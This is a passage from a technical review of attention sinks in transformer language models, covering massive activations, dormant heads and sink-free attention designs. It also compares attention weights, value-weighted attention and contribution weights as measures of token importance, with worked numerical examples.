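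To test this, they computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, the gradients for weights on the separator were very small, so slightly more or less attention to it would barely affect the output. This supports the no-op hypothesis, but because gradients only measure the effect of small changes in a weight, it doesn't show that the model could do without the token.

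### Deleting the first tokens

Models that generate text from left to right usually put this weight on the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They were investigating chatbots that run for days, which can't keep every token in the KV cache. If the cache keeps only the most recent tokens, text quality collapses as soon as the first tokens drop out.

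On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the 1,024 most recent tokens in its cache. With the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent, its perplexity was 5.40. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity rose only to 5.60. The model's performance therefore depended on keeping some tokens at the start of the text, but hardly on which tokens they were.

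The damage varied widely between models, as these perplexities on a longer test of 400,000 tokens show:

| Model | No first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

The StreamingLLM method keeps the first four tokens along with a moving window of recent ones. It remained stable on texts of up to 4 million tokens, although the model can't use anything that has left the window. Many later eviction methods also protect the first tokens.

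Xiao and colleagues attribute the sink's position to the order of the text. Every later token can attend to the first one, so training can easily turn it into a sink. They suspected that Llama-2 needed several first tokens because its training texts were cut into chunks that began with more or less random tokens. When they trained a small model with the same learnable token at the start of every text, keeping that one token was enough.

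### How an almost empty token can be necessary

Even a head with nothing to fetch has to distribute its full weight. Spreading it evenly would add an average of unrelated value vectors to the residual stream. A head can avoid this if one token has a key that matches most queries and a value vector close to zero. Writing $s$ for that token, the head's output is

$$o_i = \alpha_{is}\,\tilde{v}_s + \sum_{j \ne s} \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde{v}_j$$

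If $\tilde{v}_s$ is close to zero, only the second term matters, and its weights add up to $1 - \alpha_{is}$. With 95% of the weight on the sink, the other tokens share 5%, and the head adds little.

Deleting the sink from the cache multiplies each remaining weight by $1/(1 - \alpha_{is})$, which is 20 in this example. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds a vector 20 times as long, and the same happens in many other heads at once. Xiao and colleagues also attribute the collapse to losing a large part of the softmax's denominator.

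Measurements of real models support the first half of this account. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's key and value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. A short key should lower the attention score, since a dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. But the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as many queries, which more than makes up for its length. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's value vector in Llama-3.1-8B is also short after multiplication by the output matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues had already reported short vectors at BERT's separator token.

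A sink's importance therefore depends on which of the three meanings is used. Its share of the output is small. Deleting it can ruin the prediction, but zeroing its value vector, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone do, should change the prediction much less. It is among the most useful tokens in the cache for future queries, because nearly all of those queries will put weight on it.

Someone might hide a distracting first token in a heat map and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. In the example, this would multiply the remaining weights by 20 and make an idle head look as active as any other.

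### When sinks appear

Gu and colleagues measure sinks by counting heads. For each head they average the weight that the first token receives from all $T$ tokens, and they count the head if the average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. In a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads,

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h} \mathbb{1}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{i1} > \epsilon\Big)$$

They use $\epsilon = 0.3$ and texts of 64 tokens, where the average would be about 0.07 if the weights were spread evenly. The threshold is arbitrary, and the sink rate tends to fall for longer texts, so sink rates are comparable only when they use the same threshold and text length.

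On ordinary text, the sink rate was 99% in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL. It was still 91% in LLaMA3-8B when the input was random tokens, which confirms that the sink doesn't depend on meaning. The rate fell to zero when the input was one token repeated 64 times. Gu and colleagues prove that in models of this type, a run of identical tokens at the start of a text produces identical vectors, so the tokens share the weight equally. Training a model to follow instructions had little effect on its sinks.

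To find out which conditions produce sinks, they trained many small models of about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. Sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into a run of 20,000. They were weaker at low learning rates and disappeared when the training data was scarce. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised the sink rate from 15% without it to 41% at a setting of 0.5. Much stronger penalties removed the sinks but also damaged the model. The type of position encoding hardly mattered, as sinks formed even without one. The sink moved from the first token to the second or third when every training text had the same token in that position.

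Their most informative experiment changed the softmax itself. They replaced it with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}\big(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\big)$$

When sigmoid attention replaces softmax, the weights no longer have to sum to 1, so a head can give every token a weight near 0. This change lowered the sink rate from 18.18% to 0.44%, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1 only for the measurement. When the model itself divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, the rate rose to 30.24%, so the requirement that weights sum to 1 is at least part of the cause of attention sinks. In models with 1 billion parameters, sigmoid attention lowered the sink rate from 45.11% to 2.46% and raised the validation loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. These experiments don't show whether the result holds for much larger models.

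### Massive activations

Sink tokens also stand out in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B as it processes a short sentence. Of about 40,000 numbers, at most four, called massive activations, were far larger than the rest, the largest around 10,000 times the median. They always appeared in the same two entries of the vector, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In this model they arise abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

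Massive activations can produce a sink through normalisation. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard size. If two entries are thousands of times larger than the rest, the rescaled vector contains little else. Different sink tokens therefore end up with almost the same vector and key, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains. A head can then learn queries that match this key in any text. The massive activations come from a few early feed-forward layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces their appearance to a single entry in the input of one such layer.

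Sun and colleagues tested how much LLaMA2-7B depends on its massive activations by changing them at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero sent the model's perplexity to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. When the massive activations were instead set to their average over 100 other texts, perplexity on one test set stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. The model therefore can't work without these values, even though they contain almost no information about the text being processed.

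Why would training produce such extreme numbers? Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the answer in the gradients that flow backwards through the model during training. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at a head's weighted sum of values for token $t$, the gradient at token $s$'s value vector is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} \alpha_{ts}\, g_t$$

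A token that receives weight from thousands of later tokens also receives gradients from them. Chen and colleagues found that the first token's gradient at the input of the attention layers was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. The normalisation step divides a gradient by roughly the length of the vector it rescales, so a very long vector reduces the gradient that reaches the earlier layers. On this account, sinks give rise to massive activations, which keep training stable.

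If this account is right, weakening the gradients by other means should make massive activations unnecessary. Chen and colleagues trained models with a component that weakens the gradients, and the massive activations shrank while the sinks remained. Guo and colleagues had earlier trained a three-layer model with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. The first token's vector no longer grew to an extreme length, but the model still had sinks. Sinks can therefore form without massive activations, though massive activations may be the usual way they form in large models.

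These large gradients are consistent with the tiny ones that Clark and colleagues measured in BERT. With the other weights held fixed, the gradient for the weight $\alpha_{ts}$ is the dot product of $g_t$ and $v_s$, so a short value vector keeps it small. The gradient for the value vector grows with the attention weights on the sink, which are large. The same sink can therefore look unimportant or very important, depending on which gradient is computed.

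### Dormant heads

To study how sinks form, Guo and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language of 64 characters. The next character usually depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. But after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character copies the one before the trigger. The feed-forward network can learn the ordinary rule without attention, so the model needs its single attention head only after a trigger.

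After a trigger, the trained head attended to the character it had to copy. Otherwise it put most of its weight on the start token, whose value vector had become very short. Zeroing the head's output ruined the copying but left the other predictions intact. Guo and colleagues call a head active when it adds much to the residual stream and dormant when it adds little.

They found a similar head in Llama 2-7B, head 25 of layer 16, which is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on computer code. Removing the head's output made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions for Wikipedia. A large weight on the sink therefore indicates that the head is doing little for the current text, not that the sink token influenced the answer.

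In their theory, two effects reinforce each other. When the start token's value vector is small, a head can put weight on that token and add almost nothing to its output, so training raises the token's attention scores. As its weight grows, any content left in its value vector disturbs more predictions, so training shrinks the vector further. In a simplified model with the value vector held fixed, they prove that the score grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time. In the published checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, the sinks' value vectors shrank and the first token's attention scores rose between training steps 10,000 and 100,000, as the theory predicts.

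The theorem also allows stable solutions in which the sink's score is small, so it doesn't show that a sink must form, although the models that Guo and colleagues trained ended up with large scores. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs sinks for tasks in which a model must respond to a trigger. Guo and colleagues found that sinks depended on the softmax in their own task too. A head with ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero, learned the artificial language without forming a sink.

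### Rival accounts of what sinks do

Gu and colleagues describe a sink as a key bias, a fixed key that stores surplus attention. They tested this by giving each head an extra learnable key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. The first token's sink rate fell from 18.18% to zero, while 73.34% of heads had a sink on the extra key. The validation loss was almost unchanged. Adding a value vector without a key had almost no effect on the first token's sink. When the extra key had a long fixed value vector instead of a zero one, the sink moved back to the first token. The heads evidently use a key that attracts weight together with a value that adds little, and they use the first token for this only when no better option is available.

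Sun and colleagues had proposed a related account in which the sink's value also matters. In LLaMA2-7B, the sinks contributed nearly the same amount to the attention output for every query, so the layer was in effect adding a constant. GPT-2 models with explicit learnable keys and values did not develop massive activations and performed as well as the standard version. But Gu and colleagues' models reached the same loss with a value of exactly zero, so the constant doesn't seem to be essential, at least in small models.

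Neither experiment explains what a network gains from having so many heads that add little. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks prevent over-mixing. Attention replaces part of each token's vector with an average of other tokens' vectors. After dozens of layers, the vectors could become so similar that the model can no longer tell the tokens apart. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on how strongly a change in one token can affect another token's final vector. To compute it, they multiply the attention weights along each path through the layers from one token to the other, then add up the results for all paths. A sink takes weight away from these paths, which lowers the limit.

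In Gemma 7B, the effect of changing one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the start token was removed. The theory also predicts stronger sinks in models that process longer texts, because there are more tokens to mix. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and became more common with longer texts, although all the models reached a similar loss.

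Larger models should also have stronger sinks. With a strict threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues measured these sink rates in the Llama 3.1 family:

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

The experiment on text length is the best evidence for this account, because it changes one factor and keeps the amount of training data fixed. The evidence on model size is weaker. With the lower threshold of 0.3, Gu and colleagues compared five families of models and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia. In the Gemma experiment, removing the start token may have done more than increase mixing. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from a small model they had trained with a start token in every text, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Similar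 damage to Gemma could explain why it became more sensitive to a changed word.

The no-op and over-mixing accounts are compatible, because the first describes what a single head does and the second describes why that could benefit a deep network. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) argue that sinks that appear later in a text have a different role, which is to mark the tokens that attend to them. They call this process "catch, tag, release". The tokens that follow the sink attend to it, and its value vector adds the same large component, the tag, to each of them. Later layers can use the tag to identify which tokens belong together.

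Zhang and colleagues found a head in Phi-3 Medium with two sinks in one prompt. The head's outputs fell into two clusters according to which sink each token attended to, and the same clusters were visible 14 layers later. They also constructed a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. All the numbers after the separator attend to it in the first layer and receive a tag. The last token then attends equally to all tagged tokens in the second layer and averages their numbers. The construction proves that a transformer can solve the task this way, but not that it must. The clusters in Phi-3 suggest that later layers use such tags, but clustering alone doesn't show that they do.

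Zhang and colleagues believe that the no-op and bias accounts explain the sink at the first token, and that their own account explains later sinks. If so, a bright column on a heat map would mean that the head is adding almost nothing if the column is at the first token, but could mean that the head is copying a label to all the tokens after it if the column is at a later one. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest another role, in which a sink opposes the contributions of other tokens.

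Research from 2026 also suggests that attention sinks have no single explanation. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identified the components that create the first-token sink in GPT-2 and noted that each is missing from some other model that still has sinks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) similarly warns that sinks that look alike can result from different computations. Sinks can also form in a model's middle layers. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) studied 11 model families and found that these sinks are weaker than the first token's, arise around where it weakens, and last for a varying number of layers.

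*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and reports sinks in most kinds of transformer, including those that process images. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports sinks inside the image in seven of ten models that combine images and text. In the layer where the effect was strongest, these sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of all attention to the image. Whether a model had them depended largely on the language model it was built on. An attention heat map over a photograph can therefore highlight regions for reasons that have little to do with what those regions show.

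### Models without sinks

If sinks exist because a head can't otherwise do nothing, a model that offers another way shouldn't need them. The simplest proposal adds 1 to the softmax's denominator:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{1 + \sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}$$

This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with a key and a value of zero, so the weights on the real tokens can sum to less than 1. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model this way, and it still relied on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 19.90 with one of them in the cache and 18.01 with four. One likely reason is that the imaginary token's score is always 0, so a head can move its weight there only by making all the real scores strongly negative. A learnable key, as in Gu and colleagues' experiment, doesn't have this limitation.

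Gated attention leaves the softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by numbers that the model computes from the current token:

$$o_i' = g_i \odot \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. When the gate $g_i$ is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of its weights. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with such gates had no attention sink after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, a much larger scale than the sigmoid experiments. Some newer designs also limit softmax attention to some of their layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one that combines three layers of linear attention, which store the past in a fixed-size memory, with one gated layer that can attend to the whole text.

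Removing sinks doesn't necessarily make attention weights a better measure of importance. Sun and colleagues expected that explicit biases could make attention maps easier to interpret, but their experiments tested the effect on massive activations, not on interpretability. Their expectation is plausible for designs that add an extra key with a value of zero. When a head in such a design is dormant, its weights on the real tokens are all small, so its heat map would be nearly blank unless rescaled.

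A gate could make attention weights more misleading. In an ordinary model, a large weight on the sink indicates that a head is idle. A gated head can put a weight of 0.7 on a meaningful word while its gate is nearly closed, so the word looks decisive but contributes almost nothing. Interpreting these weights requires knowing the gate as well as the value vectors.

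## Scaling attention by the length of the value vector

A simple way to account for the value vectors is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this score in 2020, and later papers call it value-weighted attention:

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\,\tilde{v}_j\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|\tilde{v}_j\|$$

The score corresponds exactly to an intervention. If someone sets token $j$'s projected value vector to zero in one head and leaves all the weights alone, the head's output loses a single term of its sum:

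$$\big\|\, o_i - o_i^{(\tilde{v}_j = 0)} \big\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|\tilde{v}_j\|$$

Value-weighted attention is the distance that the head's output moves when the token's value disappears. These are the scores in the three-token example:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of projected value vector | Value-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 |

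The tokens rank A, B, C by attention weight but B, C, A by value-weighted attention. Token A receives 70% of the weight but changes the output least.

This holds only if the weights stay fixed. Deleting token A would make the softmax divide its weight between B and C, and the head's output would move by 1.34. Deleting B would move it by 0.46 and deleting C by 0.30, so A would rank first again. Value-weighted attention measures what a token added to the output, which can differ greatly from how much the output would change if that token were deleted.

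Kobayashi and colleagues compare an attention weight on its own to a gradient, because both leave out the size of the vector they apply to. Multiplying the weight by the vector's length is like multiplying a gradient by the input.

### Value norms in BERT

If all the projected value vectors in a head had the same length, the correction would change nothing. To see how much the lengths vary, Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia sequences from Clark and colleagues' study. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of a head's vector lengths divided by their mean) averaged 0.22 across heads, so a typical vector was within about 22% of its head's mean length. In the head with the greatest variation, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

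A difference of 22% can reorder only tokens with similar weights. The correction matters more for tokens whose vectors are consistently short, and in BERT these are the tokens that attract the most attention. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones:

| Token type | Rank correlation |
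|---|---|
| Separator token | −0.69 |
| Classification token that opens each input | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The separator token had large attention weights but short value vectors, so its value-weighted attention was generally small. This supports the view that heads use it as a no-op. For ordinary words, attention weight and vector length were almost unrelated. These correlations pool all 144 heads, so they partly reflect differences between heads. The heads that put the most weight on the separator tended to have the shortest vectors for it.

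Vector length also varied with how common a word is. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked BERT's vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word and averaged each token's weight and length over all heads. The correlation with frequency rank was 0.75 for length and 0.06 for weight, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors but received hardly more attention. Without special tokens, commas and full stops, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT seems to limit the contribution of common words mainly by giving them shorter vectors. This fits the idea that words like "the" carry little information, but the experiment didn't test how much each word affected BERT's predictions.

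The variation in length comes mainly from the head's matrices. The vectors entering a layer vary less in length, with an average coefficient of variation of 0.12, because BERT normalises them at the end of the previous layer. In the heads that Kobayashi and colleagues examined, the value and output matrices together stretched some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others. The length of a token's vector in a given head therefore depends largely on the direction of its input vector, so the same token can have a long vector in one head and a short one in another.

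### A test on word alignment

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the score on word alignment, the task of matching words in a translation to the source words they correspond to. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and matched each English word to the German word with the highest score. They then compared these matches with a reference set of alignments using the alignment error rate, which is lower when the two agree better.

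The translation model reads one English word at each step and predicts the next, so its attention to the German sentence could match either word. Kobayashi and colleagues tested both options, and averaged the error rates (in percent) over five training runs:

| Score | Matched with the predicted word | Matched with the word just read |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, average of all layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
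| Value-weighted attention, average of all layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Attention weight, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Value-weighted attention, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |

The best error rate, 25.0, is between those of two word-alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0). In a second model with eight heads per layer instead of four, the best layer's error rate for the word just read was 38.7 with attention weights and 26.3 with value-weighted attention.

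Because finding the best layer requires the reference alignments, Kobayashi and colleagues also tried choosing the layer that added the longest vectors on average. For the word just read, the layer chosen this way had the same error rate of 25.0. For the predicted word, the error rate was 83.0, far worse than the average layer's, and they left explaining this to future work.

Most of the improvement came from the marker at the end of the German sentence. The model gave it large weights, but its value vectors were short, so scaling by length removed many false matches. Some of the improvement may also come from how the two methods combine heads. The attention version adds up the heads' weights, while the value-weighted version adds up their vectors before measuring the length, so a head that contributes a short vector has little effect on the result.

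The test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. A German word may help a translation model even if the reference doesn't link it to the English one, but an error rate based on the reference would count its use as a mistake.

### Value norms in newer language models

Generative language models show the same pattern at their attention sinks. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured value vectors in five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. In every model, the length of the first token's value vector was typically 5% to 30% of the median length in the same head. *OScaR* (2026) also reports unusually short value vectors at sink positions, though it tested text-only models on a single prompt of four short sentences.

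A token's value vector can also shrink partway through a model. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* describes tokens in LLaMA2-7B-Chat that behaved normally up to layer 22 and then became sinks. Their value norms were close to average before that layer and close to the first token's afterwards. The words didn't change, so the short vectors must be associated with being a sink rather than with the word itself.

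Some sinks have long value vectors. In *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024), LLaMA2-7B-chat usually had two sinks, the first token and the first full stop or line break, with value norms near zero in most heads of layers 3 to 31. But in some heads of the last layer, the second sink had a much longer value vector than other tokens and received less attention. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a sink with both a large weight and a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. We therefore can't tell whether a sink is harmless without checking its value vector.

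It is less clear how much the correction changes the ranking of ordinary tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues found that, apart from the first token, value norms within a head were similar enough to treat as constant, but Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe describe the norms as highly uneven in all layers and heads. The disagreement may come partly from the sinks, which only Mudarisov and colleagues excluded. The two groups also defined length differently.

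In Llama-3.1-8B, the sink seems to account for most of the difference. Cunningham and Muça Cirone computed the entropy of each set of scores, which is low when a few tokens dominate and higher when the scores are spread out. With the first token included, the average entropy was 1.21 for attention and 2.30 for value-weighted attention. Without it, the two were almost equal, at 2.61 and 2.58.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also did not ablate the sinks in their main tests, and value-weighted attention still identified important tokens better than attention did. They applied each cut-off across a whole layer, so part of the advantage could come from comparing tokens across heads. Value-weighted attention gives a weight of 0.2 a higher score in a head that adds long vectors than in one that adds short ones.

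Even after scaling, the sink can have the highest score. Mudarisov and colleagues recorded which token most often had the highest product of weight and value norm in each head. It was the first token in about 60% of the heads in LLaMA-3.2-1B and about half of those in Gemma-7B. Suppose a sink receives 95% of the weight and its value vector is a tenth as long as the others, which all have length 1. The sink's score is 0.095, and the other tokens' scores add up to 0.05. The head adds very little in total, and the sink supplies the largest part of it. Rescaling each row of a heat map to sum to 1 would hide how small these scores are and make the sink look strong again, so value-weighted scores are better left on their original scale.

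### Choices in computing the score

Papers that report "value norms" don't always measure the same thing. They differ first in whether they use the raw value vector $v_j$ or the projected vector $\tilde{v}_j = v_j W_O$. Raw vectors are easier to obtain because they are already in the KV cache. Both Mudarisov et al. and Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe used them. But only the projected vector reaches the residual stream, and the output matrix $W_O$ can change which of two vectors is longer. For example, if $W_O$ doubles the first entry and halves the second, the raw vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length, but their projections have lengths of 2 and 0.5.

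Raw norms also depend on how scale is split between two matrices, which is arbitrary. Doubling the matrix that produces a head's values and halving $W_O$ would double the length of the head's raw value vectors without changing the projected vectors or the model's behaviour. Comparing raw norms across heads or models is therefore unsafe unless each norm is taken relative to others in the same head, as in Mudarisov and colleagues' ratios. In many newer models, several heads share one set of value vectors, so a token has one raw norm for all of them but a different projected norm in each.

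The definition of length matters less in practice. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe compared norms in a method for deleting cached tokens. On four question-answering tasks, the average F1 was 28.00 with L1, 27.70 with L2 and 27.71 with the largest single entry. L1 was best on only two of the four tasks, so this is weak evidence in its favour. The L2 norm has the advantage of not depending on the choice of coordinate axes.

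Users must also decide whether to score each head or the whole layer. For a layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add the heads' vectors first and then measure the length:

$$\Big\| \sum_{h} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}\, \tilde{v}^{(h)}_j \Big\|$$

This is how far the layer's output would move if the token's value vectors were zero in every head. Adding the head scores can give a much larger number. If one head adds (0.4, 0) from a token and another adds (−0.3, 0), their scores sum to 0.7, but the token changes the layer's output by only 0.1.

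Models such as BERT complicate the calculation by adding a fixed bias vector $b_V$ to every value. The projected vector is then $(x_j W_V + b_V)W_O$, where $x_j$ is the token's input to the layer. Because the weights sum to 1, the bias adds the same vector $b_V W_O$ to the head's output however the head distributes its attention. Kobayashi and colleagues include this bias in each token's vector, but leave out a second bias that BERT adds after combining the heads, since it isn't tied to any token. Including $b_V$ can matter a great deal for sinks, because a sink's vector may be short only because $x_j W_V$ cancels the bias. Without the bias, the vector would look long. Llama models have no such biases.

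### Why a value norm alone says little

A token has one value norm per head, and it is the same for every query. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), which compares raw and value-weighted attention as inputs to a detector of false statements, writes the correction as a matrix product:

$$A_{\text{norm}} = A \cdot \text{diag}\big(\|\tilde{v}_1\|, \dots, \|\tilde{v}_T\|\big)$$

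Each row of $A$ contains the weights for one query, and the product multiplies each column by the norm of that token's value vector. This scales the token's weights by the same factor for every query, so the norms contain no information about which queries use the token. In the three-token example, C has the longest vector, but B moves the output more because it has twice C's weight. For another query that gave C a weight of 0.001, C's score would be only 0.003.

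Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well the attention weight and the projected norm predict a token's contribution to a layer's output in Llama-3.1-8B, as measured by a score that also takes direction into account. They divided each projected norm by the length of the layer's output. This relative norm alone explained 0.0% of the variation, while the attention weight explained 5.5% and the product of the two explained 48.9%. When they excluded the first token, the weight alone explained 44.9% and the product 57.9%. The norm is therefore useful for correcting the weight, especially at the sink, but almost useless by itself.

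The norm can still describe a token in general terms. In BERT, it reflects how rare the word is. In their study of dormant heads, Guo and colleagues found a head in layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B where the start token had the shortest value vector, followed by delimiters and then content words. A low norm in such a head suggests that few queries will get much from the token, but it doesn't show how much any particular query will get.

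### What length leaves out

Like any measure of output share, value-weighted attention doesn't show what later layers do with the vector. A long vector has little effect on the prediction if no later component uses its direction. A short vector isn't necessarily redundant, because many later components may be sensitive to it. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that the sinks' short value vectors still had a clear structure in models that combine several kinds of input. Turning the heads' outputs towards the sink's value direction, without changing their length, improved the models' performance.

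The effect of an added vector also depends on the residual stream it joins, because normalisation leaves the next layer only the direction of the stream vector. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) gives an approximation for a small change $\delta$ to a stream vector $x$ with $d$ entries:

$$\text{Norm}(x + \delta) - \text{Norm}(x) \approx \frac{\delta_\perp}{r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\,x \cdot x}$$

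Here $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the change perpendicular to $x$. An addition of length 0.40 has a tenth of the effect on a stream vector ten times as long, and the part of the addition that points along the stream vector has almost no effect. Additions with equal scores can therefore have very different effects on the next layer at different positions or depths.

The score also ignores the directions of the vectors that the head adds together. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to explain why attention to short vectors changes so little. By the same inequality, the head's output can't be longer than the sum of the value-weighted scores, but it can be much shorter. In the three-token example, the scores add up to 0.91 but the output has a length of 0.36, because A and B point in opposing directions and C is at right angles to both.

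## Adding direction: contribution weights

About half of what token B adds to the head's output in the three-token example only makes up for what A takes away. The squared length of the output shows how much such interference can matter:

$$\|o_i\|^2 = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}^2\,\|\tilde{v}_j\|^2 \;+\; \sum_{j \ne k} \alpha_{ij}\,\alpha_{ik}\;\tilde{v}_j \cdot \tilde{v}_k$$

The first sum contains the squared value-weighted scores. The second contains the dot product of every pair of vectors, which is positive if the two point in similar directions, negative if they oppose each other and zero if they are at right angles. In the example the first sum is 0.294 and the second is −0.168.

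Interference can matter more in long texts because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. Suppose a head gives equal weight to 1,000 tokens whose projected value vectors all have length 1. The output has length 1 if the vectors all point the same way, but only about 0.03 if they are all at right angles to one another. Value-weighted attention gives every token a score of 0.001 in both cases.

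### A token's share along the output

Cunningham and Muça Cirone, in work presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, measure how far each token moves the output in the direction that the output ends up taking. They project the token's vector onto the output and divide by the output's length, which gives the contribution weight:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j}{\|o_i\|^2}$$

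The tokens' vectors add up to the output, so the contribution weights for a query add up to 1:

$$\sum_{j} c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j}{\|o_i\|^2} = \frac{o_i \cdot o_i}{\|o_i\|^2} = 1$$

Attention weights also sum to 1, but contribution weights can be negative. A token with a positive one reinforces the output, and a token with a negative one opposes it. A vector at right angles to the output contributes zero, however long it is. Writing the dot product as two lengths and a cosine splits the measure into three factors:

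$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\|\tilde{v}_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

These are the values in the three-token example, where the output has a length of 0.36:

| Token | Attention weight | Relative norm | Cosine with output | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.84 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| B | 0.2 | 5.63 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 8.45 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The order is C, B, A, the reverse of the order by attention. C now ranks above B, even though B's weighted vector is longer, because A cancels part of B's effect and nothing opposes C.

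B's contribution weight of 0.60 means that if its value vector were zero, the part of the output along the original direction would shrink by 60%. The output's total length can change by a different amount. Here, the output would become (−0.21, 0.30), which is slightly longer than before and points 67 degrees away from the original direction.

Contribution weights can also exceed 1. If two tokens add 1.0 and −0.9 along the same line, the output is 0.1 and their contribution weights are 10 and −9. A few queries with strong cancellation could therefore dominate an average over many queries.

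For most of their experiments, Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the output of the whole layer as $o_i$ instead of the output of one head. The contribution weights then sum to 1 over all heads and tokens, so they can be compared across heads. The choice of output matters most for dormant heads. For example, a sink might have 95% of the attention weight and a value vector a tenth as long as the others. If the other tokens' value vectors all point in one direction, at right angles to the sink's, the sink supplies 78% of the head's output. But its share of the layer's output is tiny if other heads add much longer vectors.

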